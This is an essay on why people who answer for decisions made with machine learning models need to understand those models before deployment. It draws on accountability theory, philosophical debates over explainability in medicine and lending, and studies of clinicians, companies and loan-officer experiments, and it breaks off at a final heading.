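# Why people who answer for an AI system's decisions need to understand it before deployment

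## Who has to answer for a decision made with a model

Lenders, hospitals, courts and public agencies use machine learning models to help make many of their decisions about people. These programs derive a rule from past cases and apply it to new ones. An organisation that hands part of a decision to a model must still give reasons for that decision to those with a right to ask for them. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how well, and how early, the organisation's people must understand the model to do this.

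Suppose a lender has bought a credit-scoring model. A loan officer enters an applicant's income, debts and payment history, and the model returns a score for how likely she is to repay. The score is below the lender's cut-off, so the officer turns her down. When she asks why, the officer can truthfully say that her score was too low. But she may well then ask what made it low, or why a score should decide the matter, and the officer may be unable to answer.

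The company that built the model is its *provider*. The lender is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own decisions. A bank that trains its own model is both provider and deployer. The loan officer is the *end user*, which here means someone inside an organisation who works with a model's output, though in everyday software use the term often means the customer. The applicant is the *affected person*. The outside reviewers are a regulator, a court, an auditor, and perhaps an ombudsman who takes up her complaint.

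The employee who tells an applicant about a decision may not have made it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine learning system by role. In one of its examples, a loan application, the customer-facing employee is an operator who "simply communicates the decision to the applicant". The lender's senior staff are the decision-makers, because they settled in advance what would follow from each score. An applicant who questions the decision is therefore asking someone who chose neither the model nor the cut-off. In a hospital, the doctor consults the model and advises on treatment, and a medical authority would hold the doctor responsible for it, but the patient makes the final choice. Tomsett and colleagues report that they discussed which of the two to call the decision-maker.

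### What it means to be accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens proposed this definition for the study of European Union institutions. It is narrower than ordinary usage, in which "accountable" is a loose term of praise, and he complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

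Suppose a regulator notices that the lender has begun to refuse far more people who recently changed jobs. The lender is the actor and the regulator is the forum. The lender has to explain that the model treats a short job history as a sign that a borrower will default, and justify why that is an acceptable ground for refusing someone a loan. The regulator can then ask more questions, conclude that the lender acted badly, and fine it.

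Much of what is called accountability does not meet this definition. A lender that posts its model's documentation on a website is being transparent, but no particular body has to examine the documentation, so Bovens would not count this as accountability. Scholars disagreed more about the requirement of consequences, since some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens held that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes answering to someone from only providing information. The definition still uses the milder word "consequences" so that it can include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people.

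It is less clear whether the applicant herself is a forum. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi treat her as one in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their account, the bank answers to its customer for how it assessed her creditworthiness, and she asks for an explanation and may get the decision revised. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) treats the public as a third party, separate from the companies that act and the regulators that question them, with courts often arbitrating. This second view seems closer to what happens when a lender ignores an applicant's letter, because without a regulator or court behind her, she gets an answer only if the lender chooses to give one.

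AI researchers have largely kept Bovens's definition. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies it to the records that organisations keep about their algorithmic systems. *LAAF* (2026) applies it to products built on language models, and adds explicit standards and a defined process for calling the actor to account. The standards are useful because a regulator with no standard for fair lending could not tell whether the refusal was wrong, however much explanation it collected.

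Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, treats the AI system itself as the actor that should be accountable, and complains that in too many cases people cannot question it, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a bolder proposal by Floridi and Sanders, who would call some artificial agents morally accountable but not responsible, and would modify or delete a bad one. The entry also describes Johnson's objection that this turns attention away from the people who build and deploy such systems and leaves open who should make amends. The loan case supports the objection, because deleting the lender's model would still leave the applicant without a loan or an answer.

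Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, count blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability. They draw on a 1996 paper by Helen Nissenbaum, who compared it to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The temptation to blame the computer has probably grown now that language models can produce a fluent reply to "why did you refuse her?", and *Follow the Norm* (2026) warns that humanlike systems encourage users to treat them as accountable persons. But a fluent reply meets only part of Bovens's definition, which also includes facing consequences, and a penalty such as a fine has no effect on a model.

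### Answering, being at fault and paying

Accountability, responsibility and liability differ in practice. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the terms overlap in common use. They are even easier to confuse in French, German, Dutch and Japanese, which Bovens notes have no exact equivalent of "accountability".

A person is responsible for something if they did it or if it was their task. For example, an analyst at the provider might carelessly drop two years of repayment records from the training data, and creditworthy people might miss out on loans because of it. She would be responsible for that even if nobody found out.

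Someone who did nothing wrong can still be held accountable. A head of lending who joined the company last month may have to explain to the regulator why it refused a series of loan applications the year before.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm, and it can exist without fault. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of strict liability in US product law. A person injured by a poorly designed product can recover damages without the court considering how the manufacturer arrived at the design.

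If people wanted only compensation, a company could pay for its model's mistakes without understanding them. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms because it gives companies a motive to take extraordinary care. That motive may well lead a company to study its model, but a company could also treat the payments as a cost of doing business. The case for understanding the model therefore has to rest mainly on the duty to explain and justify the model's decisions.

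### Who speaks for the organisation

Even when the lender clearly has to answer for a decision, it may be hard to tell who at the lender should. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider cannot work out who did what. Machine learning adds to the number of people involved. Cooper and colleagues describe one group that frames the task and selects the data, others who choose the type of model, train it many times and pick the best version, and another group that monitors it in use. Any of them may be working with a general-purpose model that a different company trained.

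Bovens describes four ways for a forum to decide whom to hold accountable. It can hold the organisation as a whole accountable, as courts and regulators often do to avoid searching for individual culprits. It can turn to the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and questions subordinates in private. It can pick any member and hold that person answerable for everything, which Bovens considers hard to defend morally outside small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, as disciplinary tribunals do with doctors. This last practice affects some end users more than others. A doctor who followed a model's bad advice may have to defend that choice personally, whereas a loan officer who applied the lender's cut-off can usually say that the responsibility lies with their superiors.

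The regulator is likely to question the lender, the board to question the head of credit, and the head of credit, who did not build the model either, to question the provider. The lender remains responsible even though it bought the model from outside. *Transparency and Accountability* notes that whoever builds third-party components into a product is typically responsible for the whole product, as a carmaker is for a car with defective tyres. The lender therefore depends on the provider for answers that the lender must give in its own name.

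### Why nobody may know the answer

Everyone in that chain may be willing to answer and still not know the reason for the decision. One possible cause is the model's complexity. It may contain millions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted past cases. An engineer can inspect every number and still be unable to trace how this applicant's details led to her score. Such a model is *opaque* in the strict sense, because even people who can see its code can't explain its scores.

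Trade secrecy can also keep people from understanding a model, even a fairly simple one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of risk scores that judges in several US states used in parole and sentencing decisions. A 2016 investigation showed that the judges did not fully understand how the tool calculated its probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. Cooper and colleagues add that outside suppliers also cite trade secrecy when they refuse independent auditors access to their systems.

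A user's lack of training is another obstacle, and disclosing how the model works does not remove it. A loan officer who has never learned what a probability of default is will get little from a full and accurate description of the scoring formula.

Only the complexity is special to machine learning. Companies kept formulas secret long before, and users have always struggled with systems that nobody taught them to read. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, massively overdosed six patients. One operator testified that she had grown used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so she tended to ignore them. (Conventional software can also grow beyond what any single programmer comprehends. But there a person wrote each instruction for some reason, and one can at least look for the reason. Nobody wrote the rule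 that a model derives from its data.)

These causes need different remedies. A contract or a court order can require disclosure of a secret formula, and a course can teach an officer to read it, but neither helps much with a model that its own engineers cannot understand. Even a perfectly readable model would leave some questions unanswered, such as who chose the training data. Cooper and colleagues conclude that interpretability may be important for finding the accountable people but is not sufficient.

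### When someone needs to understand

People may want to understand the lender's model at three times. Before deployment, senior staff decide whether to use it, and for which applicants. During a decision, the loan officer sees one applicant's score and can accept or query it. After an error, someone has to work out why the lender refused a person who would have repaid. Each time calls for different knowledge. Tomsett and colleagues point out that safety testers before deployment examine outputs a system might produce, while auditors and investigators examine those it did produce. A test on thousands of past applicants can show how often the model errs without showing why it gave this applicant a low score.

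Accountability seems to concern only the time after an error. Bovens calls it retrospective, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also places it basically after the fact. This might be sensible because, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, explanations take time and effort, so society does not demand one for every decision. It generally demands one when the decision affected somebody else, when knowing whether it was a mistake has some value, and when there is reason to suspect that it was. The refused loan applicant meets the first two conditions straight away. She may have reason to suspect a mistake only later, for example when she learns that the lender never checked her credit report. A lender could conclude that it may use an opaque model, wait for complaints, and study the model when they come.

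This may not be good enough. Bovens observes that actors adjust their conduct because they expect to have to account for it, and that some must account for it in advance, as when a parliamentary committee makes a minister defend a position before leaving for negotiations in Brussels. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that society may want company boards to explain their decisions pre-emptively, because directors can be tempted to profit at the shareholders' expense. The lender also has to justify its own choice to rely on the model. What it learns after a complaint can help explain the refusal, but cannot show that it had good grounds for trusting the model when it put the model into use.

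Accountability may require different kinds of understanding from the loan officer, the senior staff who set the cut-off, the provider and the regulator. One of them may need to understand the model before anyone uses it, while another may only need to be able to learn about it afterwards.

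## The argument that responsibility requires understanding, and its critics

Many writers claim that accountability requires AI systems whose outputs people can explain. But, as Baum, Mantel and colleagues complain in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they do not always show how to get from the one to the other. Here is one way to fill in the steps:

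1. Whoever answers for a decision must be able to give reasons for it.
2. Where the decision rests on a model's output, those reasons include why the output deserved that weight.
3. Nobody can say why the output deserved weight without some understanding of the model.
4. Understanding that someone first seeks after an error comes too late to guide the use that led to it.

If all four premises are true, the people who will answer for a model's decisions need some understanding of it before they start using it. Most of the dispute is about premise 3, especially what "some understanding" has to include. For example, a loan officer who knows only how often the model was right last year already understands something about it.

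### Knowing what one is doing

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew what she was doing. They call the second requirement the *epistemic condition*, or knowledge condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him. To be blameworthy, he would have to be aware of what he was doing, why it was wrong, what might follow and, on some accounts, what he could have done instead.

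In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) draws on Aristotle's list of things a person can be ignorant of, which includes the instrument he is using. Philosophers have often ignored this item. Coeckelbergh applies it to a judge who relies on a reoffending score without knowing how the system produced it. She does not know her instrument well enough, so in a sense she does not know what she is doing.

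That sense is not obvious, since the judge knows that she is sentencing someone. Baum and colleagues clarify the idea by noting that one action can have several descriptions, and that a person may know it under only some of them. In their example, Herbert, a hiring manager, rejects April, a Black applicant, because an accredited system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. An explanation might have changed this. If the system had indicated that April's college, hobbies and zip code counted most heavily, Herbert might have recognised a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and become suspicious.

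The knowledge condition alone, though, gives Herbert an excuse and no duty to find anything out. A company that wanted to avoid blame could even take it as a reason to buy opaque models. (Whether anyone else is then to blame is a separate problem, which philosophers call the "responsibility gap".) Baum and colleagues derive a demand for explanations from the condition by adding that somebody ought to be responsible, partly because a manager who can expect blame has a motive to be careful. If a company wants Herbert to be responsible, it has to give him what he needs for the role.

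*Culpable ignorance* is another way to derive a duty from the knowledge condition. Most philosophers think that ignorance does not fully excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant. John would have a weaker excuse if he had thrown away the fitness centre's instruction booklet unread, because he had an obligation to learn about the equipment. Some philosophers add that he would be to blame for throwing it away only if he realised at the time that he was doing wrong. Their critics reply that people could then escape blame just by not thinking about what they were doing. The critics seem right, and a lender that never asks what data its model was built from should not escape blame so easily. It is harder to say what Herbert did wrong, since he relied on an accreditation that he had good reason to trust.

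### Owing someone an answer

Coeckelbergh's main argument, which does not depend on blame, is that responsibility is also a relation to the people a decision affects, and that they may reasonably ask "Why?". A banker who cannot tell an applicant why the AI recommended refusing her credit has failed her, even if the refusal was correct. This is a better basis for premise 1 than the knowledge condition, because April still has no answer even if Herbert's ignorance protects him from blame.

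Coeckelbergh assumes that only people can really give reasons to other people, and that an AI system has to be transparent enough to help them do it. People don't normally recite every cause of what they did, only what the listener wants and needs to know, so he suggests that those who use AI should probably not have to explain more than anyone else does. He would have society consider whether to allow so much automation at all where decisions are too fast and numerous for anyone to answer for, as in high-frequency trading.

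He leaves fairly open what the answer has to contain. April might want to know which facts about her led to the low ranking, which would require an explanation of the output. Or she might want to know why the company lets this system rank people at all, which would require a justification. A company could have a good justification and no explanation, and critics of the argument think the justification alone is often enough.

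### When the model and the person disagree

One objection to premise 2 is that a model is rarely the only basis for a decision. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) make this point about medicine in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. A doctor also has an examination, a history and test results, and can use them to explain her diagnosis even if she can't explain the model's output.

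That works well as long as the model agrees with her. Baum and colleagues describe what happens when it does not. Suppose Herbert has good but inconclusive reasons for putting April among his top three candidates, and the system leaves her out of its own. The system may be biased, or it may have picked up a pattern that Herbert missed, such as that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his decision is arbitrary either way. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when it agrees with the person and undermines their responsibility when it doesn't.

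The claim about agreement is too strong. Suppose a person and a model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so when they agree they are right almost 99% of the time. Herbert therefore learns something from agreement even without an explanation. Whether the claim about disagreement holds depends on how accurate each of them is. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that Herbert could sometimes go by past track records, but add that these may be equally good or hard to establish. Track records are hard to establish in hiring, for example, because a company seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done, and lending has the same problem.

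In any case, the objection to premise 2 does not help the loan officer, because she decides solely by applying a cut-off to a score.

### What doctors do without understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Few people would call them irresponsible for it. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used medicine's reliance on such treatments to argue that accuracy matters more than explainability, and Blackman and Veerapen treat him as the figurehead of that side of the clinical debate. London thinks that medicine knows too little about causes for a general demand for causal explanations to make sense, and that rigorous trials are often more trustworthy than the theories doctors use to explain the results. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed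 that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

If London is right, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its staff can follow it puts patients at risk. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that such a choice is a "lethal prejudice" by saying that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate but opaque ones. This is a fair practical point, because a model that doctors refuse to use helps nobody, but it doesn't show that they are right to refuse. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, think that if AI systems surpass doctors, doctors will have at least a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with those of the systems.

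Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain how someone could be justified in believing a model that nobody can follow. On their view, *computational reliabilism*, it is enough that the result comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, hospital staff may trust a dose if they have good evidence that the system is reliable. Such evidence can include comparisons of its results with known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result is not just an artefact of how the developers built the model, the system's record in earlier use, and the judgement of experts.

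Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation tools can establish whether to believe a model. A tool that shows which features drove an output is itself a complicated program, so anyone who relies on it needs a reason to believe the tool. This objection is weaker than it seems, because one could test the tool for reliability just as they recommend testing the model. They also add transparency to their own list of evidence and call it necessary, which is odd because they introduce their theory as not requiring transparency.

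London, like Durán and Jongsma, undermines the claim that one must know how the model gets from input to output. Premise 3 as stated is weaker, and these arguments don't refute it. Someone who knows how developers validated a dosing system, on which patients, and how it has performed elsewhere has some understanding of it.

The comparison with drugs also has limits, and Blackman and Veerapen collect several replies to it. One is that researchers often assume the results of a drug trial carry over to ordinary practice, but a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, then could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand where the lighting was poor. Another reply is that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient she took into account, and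 can hold back if the patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can also compare her patient with the people in a model's training data. She can do this for age or ethnicity, but many doctors would not think to compare the lighting in which the images were taken.

Both sides cite a well-known pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. It did so because hospitals gave those patients intensive care, which the data did not properly reflect. Supporters of explainability cite this as the kind of error that explanations reveal. London replies that it is an error only if the model was meant to predict the risk patients would face without that care. He seems to be right, but a hospital has to know which risk the model predicts before using it to decide whether to send patients with asthma home.

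Durán and Jongsma themselves accept that an algorithm's reliability can justify a belief without justifying an action. Suppose a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are putting safety first. The warning justifies their belief about the risk, but each doctor still has to find her own reasons for the treatment. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, discuss this gap and still see reasons for fear. In the sepsis case, however, seeing inside the algorithm would not help the doctor much. She has to weigh an infection against side effects, and she can explain how she did that without knowing how the algorithm works.

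### The charge of a double standard

People's reasoning is also hard to inspect. An intensive care doctor who decides whether to admit a patient may rely partly on intuition or implicit bias, as Abgrall, Holder and colleagues point out in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024). In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes psychological research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

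Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the argument that, because opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, it is a mistake to want it to be more transparent. One can accept that people are just as opaque and still dispute the conclusion. If judges can't explain their sentencing decisions, that is a reason to worry about judges, and it doesn't reassure a defendant with a high risk score. A lender can also test a model on thousands of invented applicants, changing one detail at a time, which it can't do with a loan officer.

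More importantly, premises 2 and 3 apply to the person who relied on the model, and the standard is no stricter than for someone who relied on a human colleague. If a doctor followed a colleague's advice and the patient died, the hospital would ask why she trusted that colleague. She could cite his training, his experience with such cases, and the reasons he gave.

Defenders of opaque models often compare them to MRI scanners, which doctors use every day without being able to explain them fully. Blackman and Veerapen largely agree with these defenders but reject the comparison, because the radiologists who interpret the images understand the physics. They prefer to compare opaque models to clinical guidelines. About half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors weigh them against everything else they know. This seems a better comparison, though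 a doctor who doubts a guideline can ask the committee to explain its reasoning.

### A model that is right 99 times in 100

Suppose a model reads scans for a hospital and gives the right yes-or-no answer 99 times in 100, and nothing about a scan predicts the model's errors. The hospital's doctors are right 90 times in 100, and their errors are independent of the model's. What should a doctor do when she disagrees with the model?

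The model is right and the doctor is wrong in 9.9% of all cases (0.99 × 0.10), while the doctor is right and the model is wrong in 0.9% (0.01 × 0.90). The model is therefore right in 11 out of every 12 disagreements, and the doctor should normally follow it. The doctor is not in Herbert's predicament, which depended on Herbert having no idea whose judgement was better.

Now suppose she follows the model and it is wrong. She can tell the patient that the hospital had tested the model on people like him, that it made a tenth as many mistakes as the doctors, and that nothing indicated that his scan was an exception. This is a real justification. She needs to know a fair amount about the testing to give it, but the critics are right that she doesn't need to know anything about how the model turns an image into an answer.

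However, this justifies the hospital's policy. It does not explain why the model failed in this patient's case or show whether it will fail on the next patient. It also depends on the convenient assumption that nobody could have identified the errors in advance.

In the earlier lender example, the model scores 10,000 applicants and gets 100 of them wrong. If 200 of the applicants had recently changed jobs, and 60 of the errors are among them, the model is wrong about 30% of these people and about 0.4% of everyone else, while its overall accuracy is still 99%. A lender that knew only the overall figure might tell a refused applicant that nobody could have seen the mistake coming. That would be false, because somebody could have checked the error rate for people who had recently changed jobs, but nobody had.

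A deployer therefore cannot just assert that a model's errors are unpredictable. It must first search them for patterns, which will give it some understanding of the model. The lender can sort past errors by job history, age or region without looking inside the model. But there are endless ways to sort them, and a lender that can see which details the model relies on has a better idea of where to begin.

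A figure from past tests also holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, in which a priest's visit was a strong sign that the patient would soon die. If the pattern of visits changed, the predictions could go wrong even though the patients were no different. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) describe the knowledge that would help. They argue in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that anyone who trusts a simplified model standing in for a complex one must know where it is accurate, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. It seems reasonable to expect people to know the same things about the model that reads the scans.

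If a hospital searches thoroughly and finds no pattern, the error rate may be all it can tell the patient. People accept this for drug side effects. An error rate is less satisfactory for a refused loan or a prison sentence, because the affected person can't contest a percentage. Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which the public put accuracy first for medical decisions such as stroke diagnosis, but valued explanations more in criminal justice.

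### Where each side is strongest

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable, sorted the arguments into nine themes and set them against their rebuttals. They found no consensus and no trend over time. They conclude that the arguments so far do not show that explainability is necessary.

The critics' strongest argument is about informed consent. Patients have never had to understand how a treatment works to consent to it, only its risks and benefits. Doctors diagnose some illnesses purely by ruling out everything else, and by one estimate up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

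Blackman and Veerapen's argument about performance is less convincing. They reason that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model cannot outperform the best model overall. This is true, but a hospital chooses among the few products it can buy. Abgrall and colleagues report that with detailed, structured medical data, interpretable models often do almost as well as complex ones.

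The argument for explainability is strongest where a model decides alone. A patient who appeals against a decision needs somebody who can go over the reasons for it, and nobody can do that when an opaque model acts by itself. Blackman and Veerapen accept this, but they think the problem goes away when a human makes the decision and uses other evidence as well. The loan officer is formally part of the decision, but she has no other evidence to weigh and no authority to depart from the cut-off, so her case is closer to that of a model deciding alone.

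### Before or after the error

Premise 4 is only that understanding gained after an error cannot guide the use that led to it. Such understanding is still worth having, because it can improve a deployer's later decisions, and Durán and Jongsma note that people generally accept after-the-fact explanations from human decision-makers. Neither point contradicts the premise, and the critics have little reason to deny it. The trials and validation they rely on also take place before a doctor trusts the model with patients. They disagree with their opponents about what people need to know by then, and much less about when they need to know it.

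Timing matters a good deal for a model that handles many cases quickly. The lender in the example could have made all 60 of its mistakes about people who had recently changed jobs before the first complaint arrived. If it had looked for groups the model misjudged before deployment, it could have sent those applications to a person instead.

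## Whether being responsible makes people seek explanations

People who will have to answer for a model's decisions may need to understand it but not want to. A head of lending who expects questions from a regulator might work hard to learn how the scoring model treats applicants, or she might prefer to be able to say that she never knew. Many people tell researchers they want explanations, though less firmly than the argument from responsibility would suggest. But in studies where people can choose whether to open an explanation, many ignore it, and some forms of responsibility make them more likely to do so.

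### What clinicians say they want

McLennan, Fiske and Celi (2024) interviewed 59 intensive care staff working in 24 countries, including 41 physicians, for *Building a house without foundations*. Most (the paper gives no exact count) were relaxed about opaque models and thought evidence that a tool was safe and useful mattered far more than an explanation of how it worked. One physician admitted to not really understanding how a pulmonary artery catheter produces its data, or how a dialysis machine does almost anything, but found the safety monitoring of such devices reassuring enough.

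Some who did want explanations were thinking of the people they might have to answer to. One physician wanted to know why a machine had reached its conclusion, both for patients' trust and for medico-legal purposes. A nurse who always had to be able to explain a decision thought the computer should probably be able to as well.

Even the relaxed participants wanted to know something about the systems they used. An anaesthetist described monitors that use a patented algorithm to turn a patient's brain activity into a single number. The anaesthetist did not much mind the secrecy but needed to know when the number could be wrong. If a pain monitor shows no problem while the patient's blood pressure and heart rate are high, the monitor may have failed, or the patient may have a problem unrelated to pain. The anaesthetist needed to know the model's limits, and a hospital could find out much of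 this by testing.

Most participants also expected clinicians to stay responsible as long as AI was one tool among others. They accepted this responsibility without asking for explanations, which counts against the idea that responsibility naturally leads people to seek them. However, the vast majority were not using AI at work, and the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so few participants can have had to tell a family why an AI tool had been wrong.

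Staff with some experience of AI tools were more troubled. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) is based on conversations with 28 clinicians, six developers and six administrators at a single National Health Service trust in the English West Midlands. Twenty-eight of the 40 participants believed clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 wanted developers or the institution to share it, so at least 11 must have held both views.

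In these interviews, people who wanted an explanation often also worried about answering for the result. A senior doctor asked how to explain an alert to a patient without seeing the logic behind it. A junior doctor whose hospital used AI to read chest X-rays feared that if it wrongly recommended an invasive test, patients would blame the doctor and not the system. A biomedical scientist described software that flagged a patient's red blood cells as a possible sign of a rare anaemia without giving a reason. The laboratory staff had to investigate by hand and were afterwards unsure how far to trust the software. Sixteen participants complained about missing explanations for rare conditions, while 15 said transparency was better in routine cases.

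Experience may explain the difference between the two groups, but the research methods could also have contributed. Nouis and colleagues asked specifically about opacity and accountability, and sorted the answers under headings chosen in advance, including "accountability & transparency". Eighteen of the 58 people they invited did not take part, and those who did may have had stronger views.

*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of 22 studies of health professionals. Clinicians mostly wanted explanations of the output in front of them, such as which of the patient's features had counted most, and they often liked to see this as a picture. They were less interested in how developers had prepared the data or how the model worked in general. In one study, Panagoulias and colleagues found that Greek medical staff rated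 the reasoning behind an AI's diagnosis as very important, particularly when it conflicted with their own. Clinicians wanted these explanations while making a decision, after the hospital had bought the model. The review can't show how explanations rank against accuracy or cost, because it only covers studies about explainability or about how well AI fits into clinical work.

### Who used explanations in companies

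A few years earlier, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). Where a company used explanation tools at all, the users were usually the machine learning engineers who had built the model and wanted to debug it before release. Subject experts, such as loan officers and content moderators, were the next most common users. The people affected by the decisions seldom saw an explanation.

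Bhatt and colleagues give several reasons why explanations rarely reached people outside the engineering team. The explanations often conflicted with what experts knew, partly because the models had learned patterns with no causal basis. Some took too long to compute for a waiting user, and some risked revealing private data. In a few companies, senior managers pressed for explainability because it was one of the company's stated principles, and it could become a formality.

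Interviewers also asked data scientists at companies that had not yet adopted such tools what they would use them for. Most of all, they wanted help with models that performed badly, but some of their reasons had to do with accountability. One company needed explanations to respond to customer complaints, and another wanted to show customers the reasons for its underwriting decisions. Financial firms had to put every model through an internal audit, and their data scientists hoped that explanations would help them pass it. People at these firms faced questions before a model went into use, and they wanted explanations early. The interviews predate today's language models, but this detail fits the later experiments rather well.

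### What the public would give up

People who are responsible for a model have to answer to members of the public, who are not responsible for it themselves. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 people considered twenty uses of AI and rated how important it was for the AI to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AIs that made the decision and AIs that only made a recommendation to a person. Further studies confirmed that people cared more about explanations when the stakes were high, and when the AI was handing out something in short supply, such as scarce vaccines.

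Nussberger and colleagues then asked participants to move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants favored accuracy. They favored it more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, even though these were the situations in which people most wanted an explanation.

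The slider probably exaggerates this. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however good its explanations are, so anyone who wanted the tool to work had to move the slider some way towards accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues suspect that their definition of accuracy, which mentioned mistakes, made it more attractive. In the largest study, with 1,344 people, the effects of stakes and scarcity were extremely small. It is safer to conclude that people value explanations but dislike accepting more errors to get them. Patients who are told only how accurate a hospital's model is may therefore raise few objections until the model makes a mistake.

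### Loan officers who preferred not to know

People can say that explanations matter without having to act on that view. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, observed what people did when their decisions could have real consequences. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender issuing $10,000 loans. They considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other rated high risk. The lender would act on a participant's answers if they were selected in a draw.

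Chan set out the plan in advance in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), aiming to recruit 2,500 participants from the online platform Prolific. To be included, participants had to pass bot and attention checks and understand that their answers would determine what the lender did. He randomly divided them into two groups. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, one group received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while the other received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. Many participants could then choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating. Depending on the version, the explanation was a vague description of how the AI worked, a breakdown of how the borrower's financial details had affected the rating, or one that also included race and gender.

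*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. The two figures may come from partly different people, because under Chan's plan only about a quarter of participants could decline the score.

A bonus that depended on repayment made people more likely to look at the score but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The increase in skipping was about 10 points when Chan had hinted that the explanation might involve race and gender. It almost vanished when he replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even. So people with money at stake avoided the explanation because it might tell them they were about to profit from discrimination, not because they disliked reading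 in general.

Participants had some reason to fear the explanations. When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating, they became 7.4 points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, against the AI's advice. Someone who wants to earn the bonus and still think of herself as fair can do both by not looking at the explanation. Chan calls this pattern consistent with wilful ignorance.

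Other people did not accept ignorance as an excuse. Chan let participants cut another participant's bonus, at a cost to themselves of one cent for every dollar cut. They were harsher on people who had followed a biased recommendation for their own gain, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had affected the recommendation. A loan officer would have much less to gain from leaving the explanation unopened if she expected outsiders to find out.

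A dollar is a small bonus, and the participants were not professional loan officers. A professional might have far more money at stake, but she also has superiors and a regulator who can ask what she knew. Chan's repayment bonus gave participants an interest in the result, which is a consequence in Bovens's terms, but no forum to which they had to explain themselves.

### An explanation worth more than people thought

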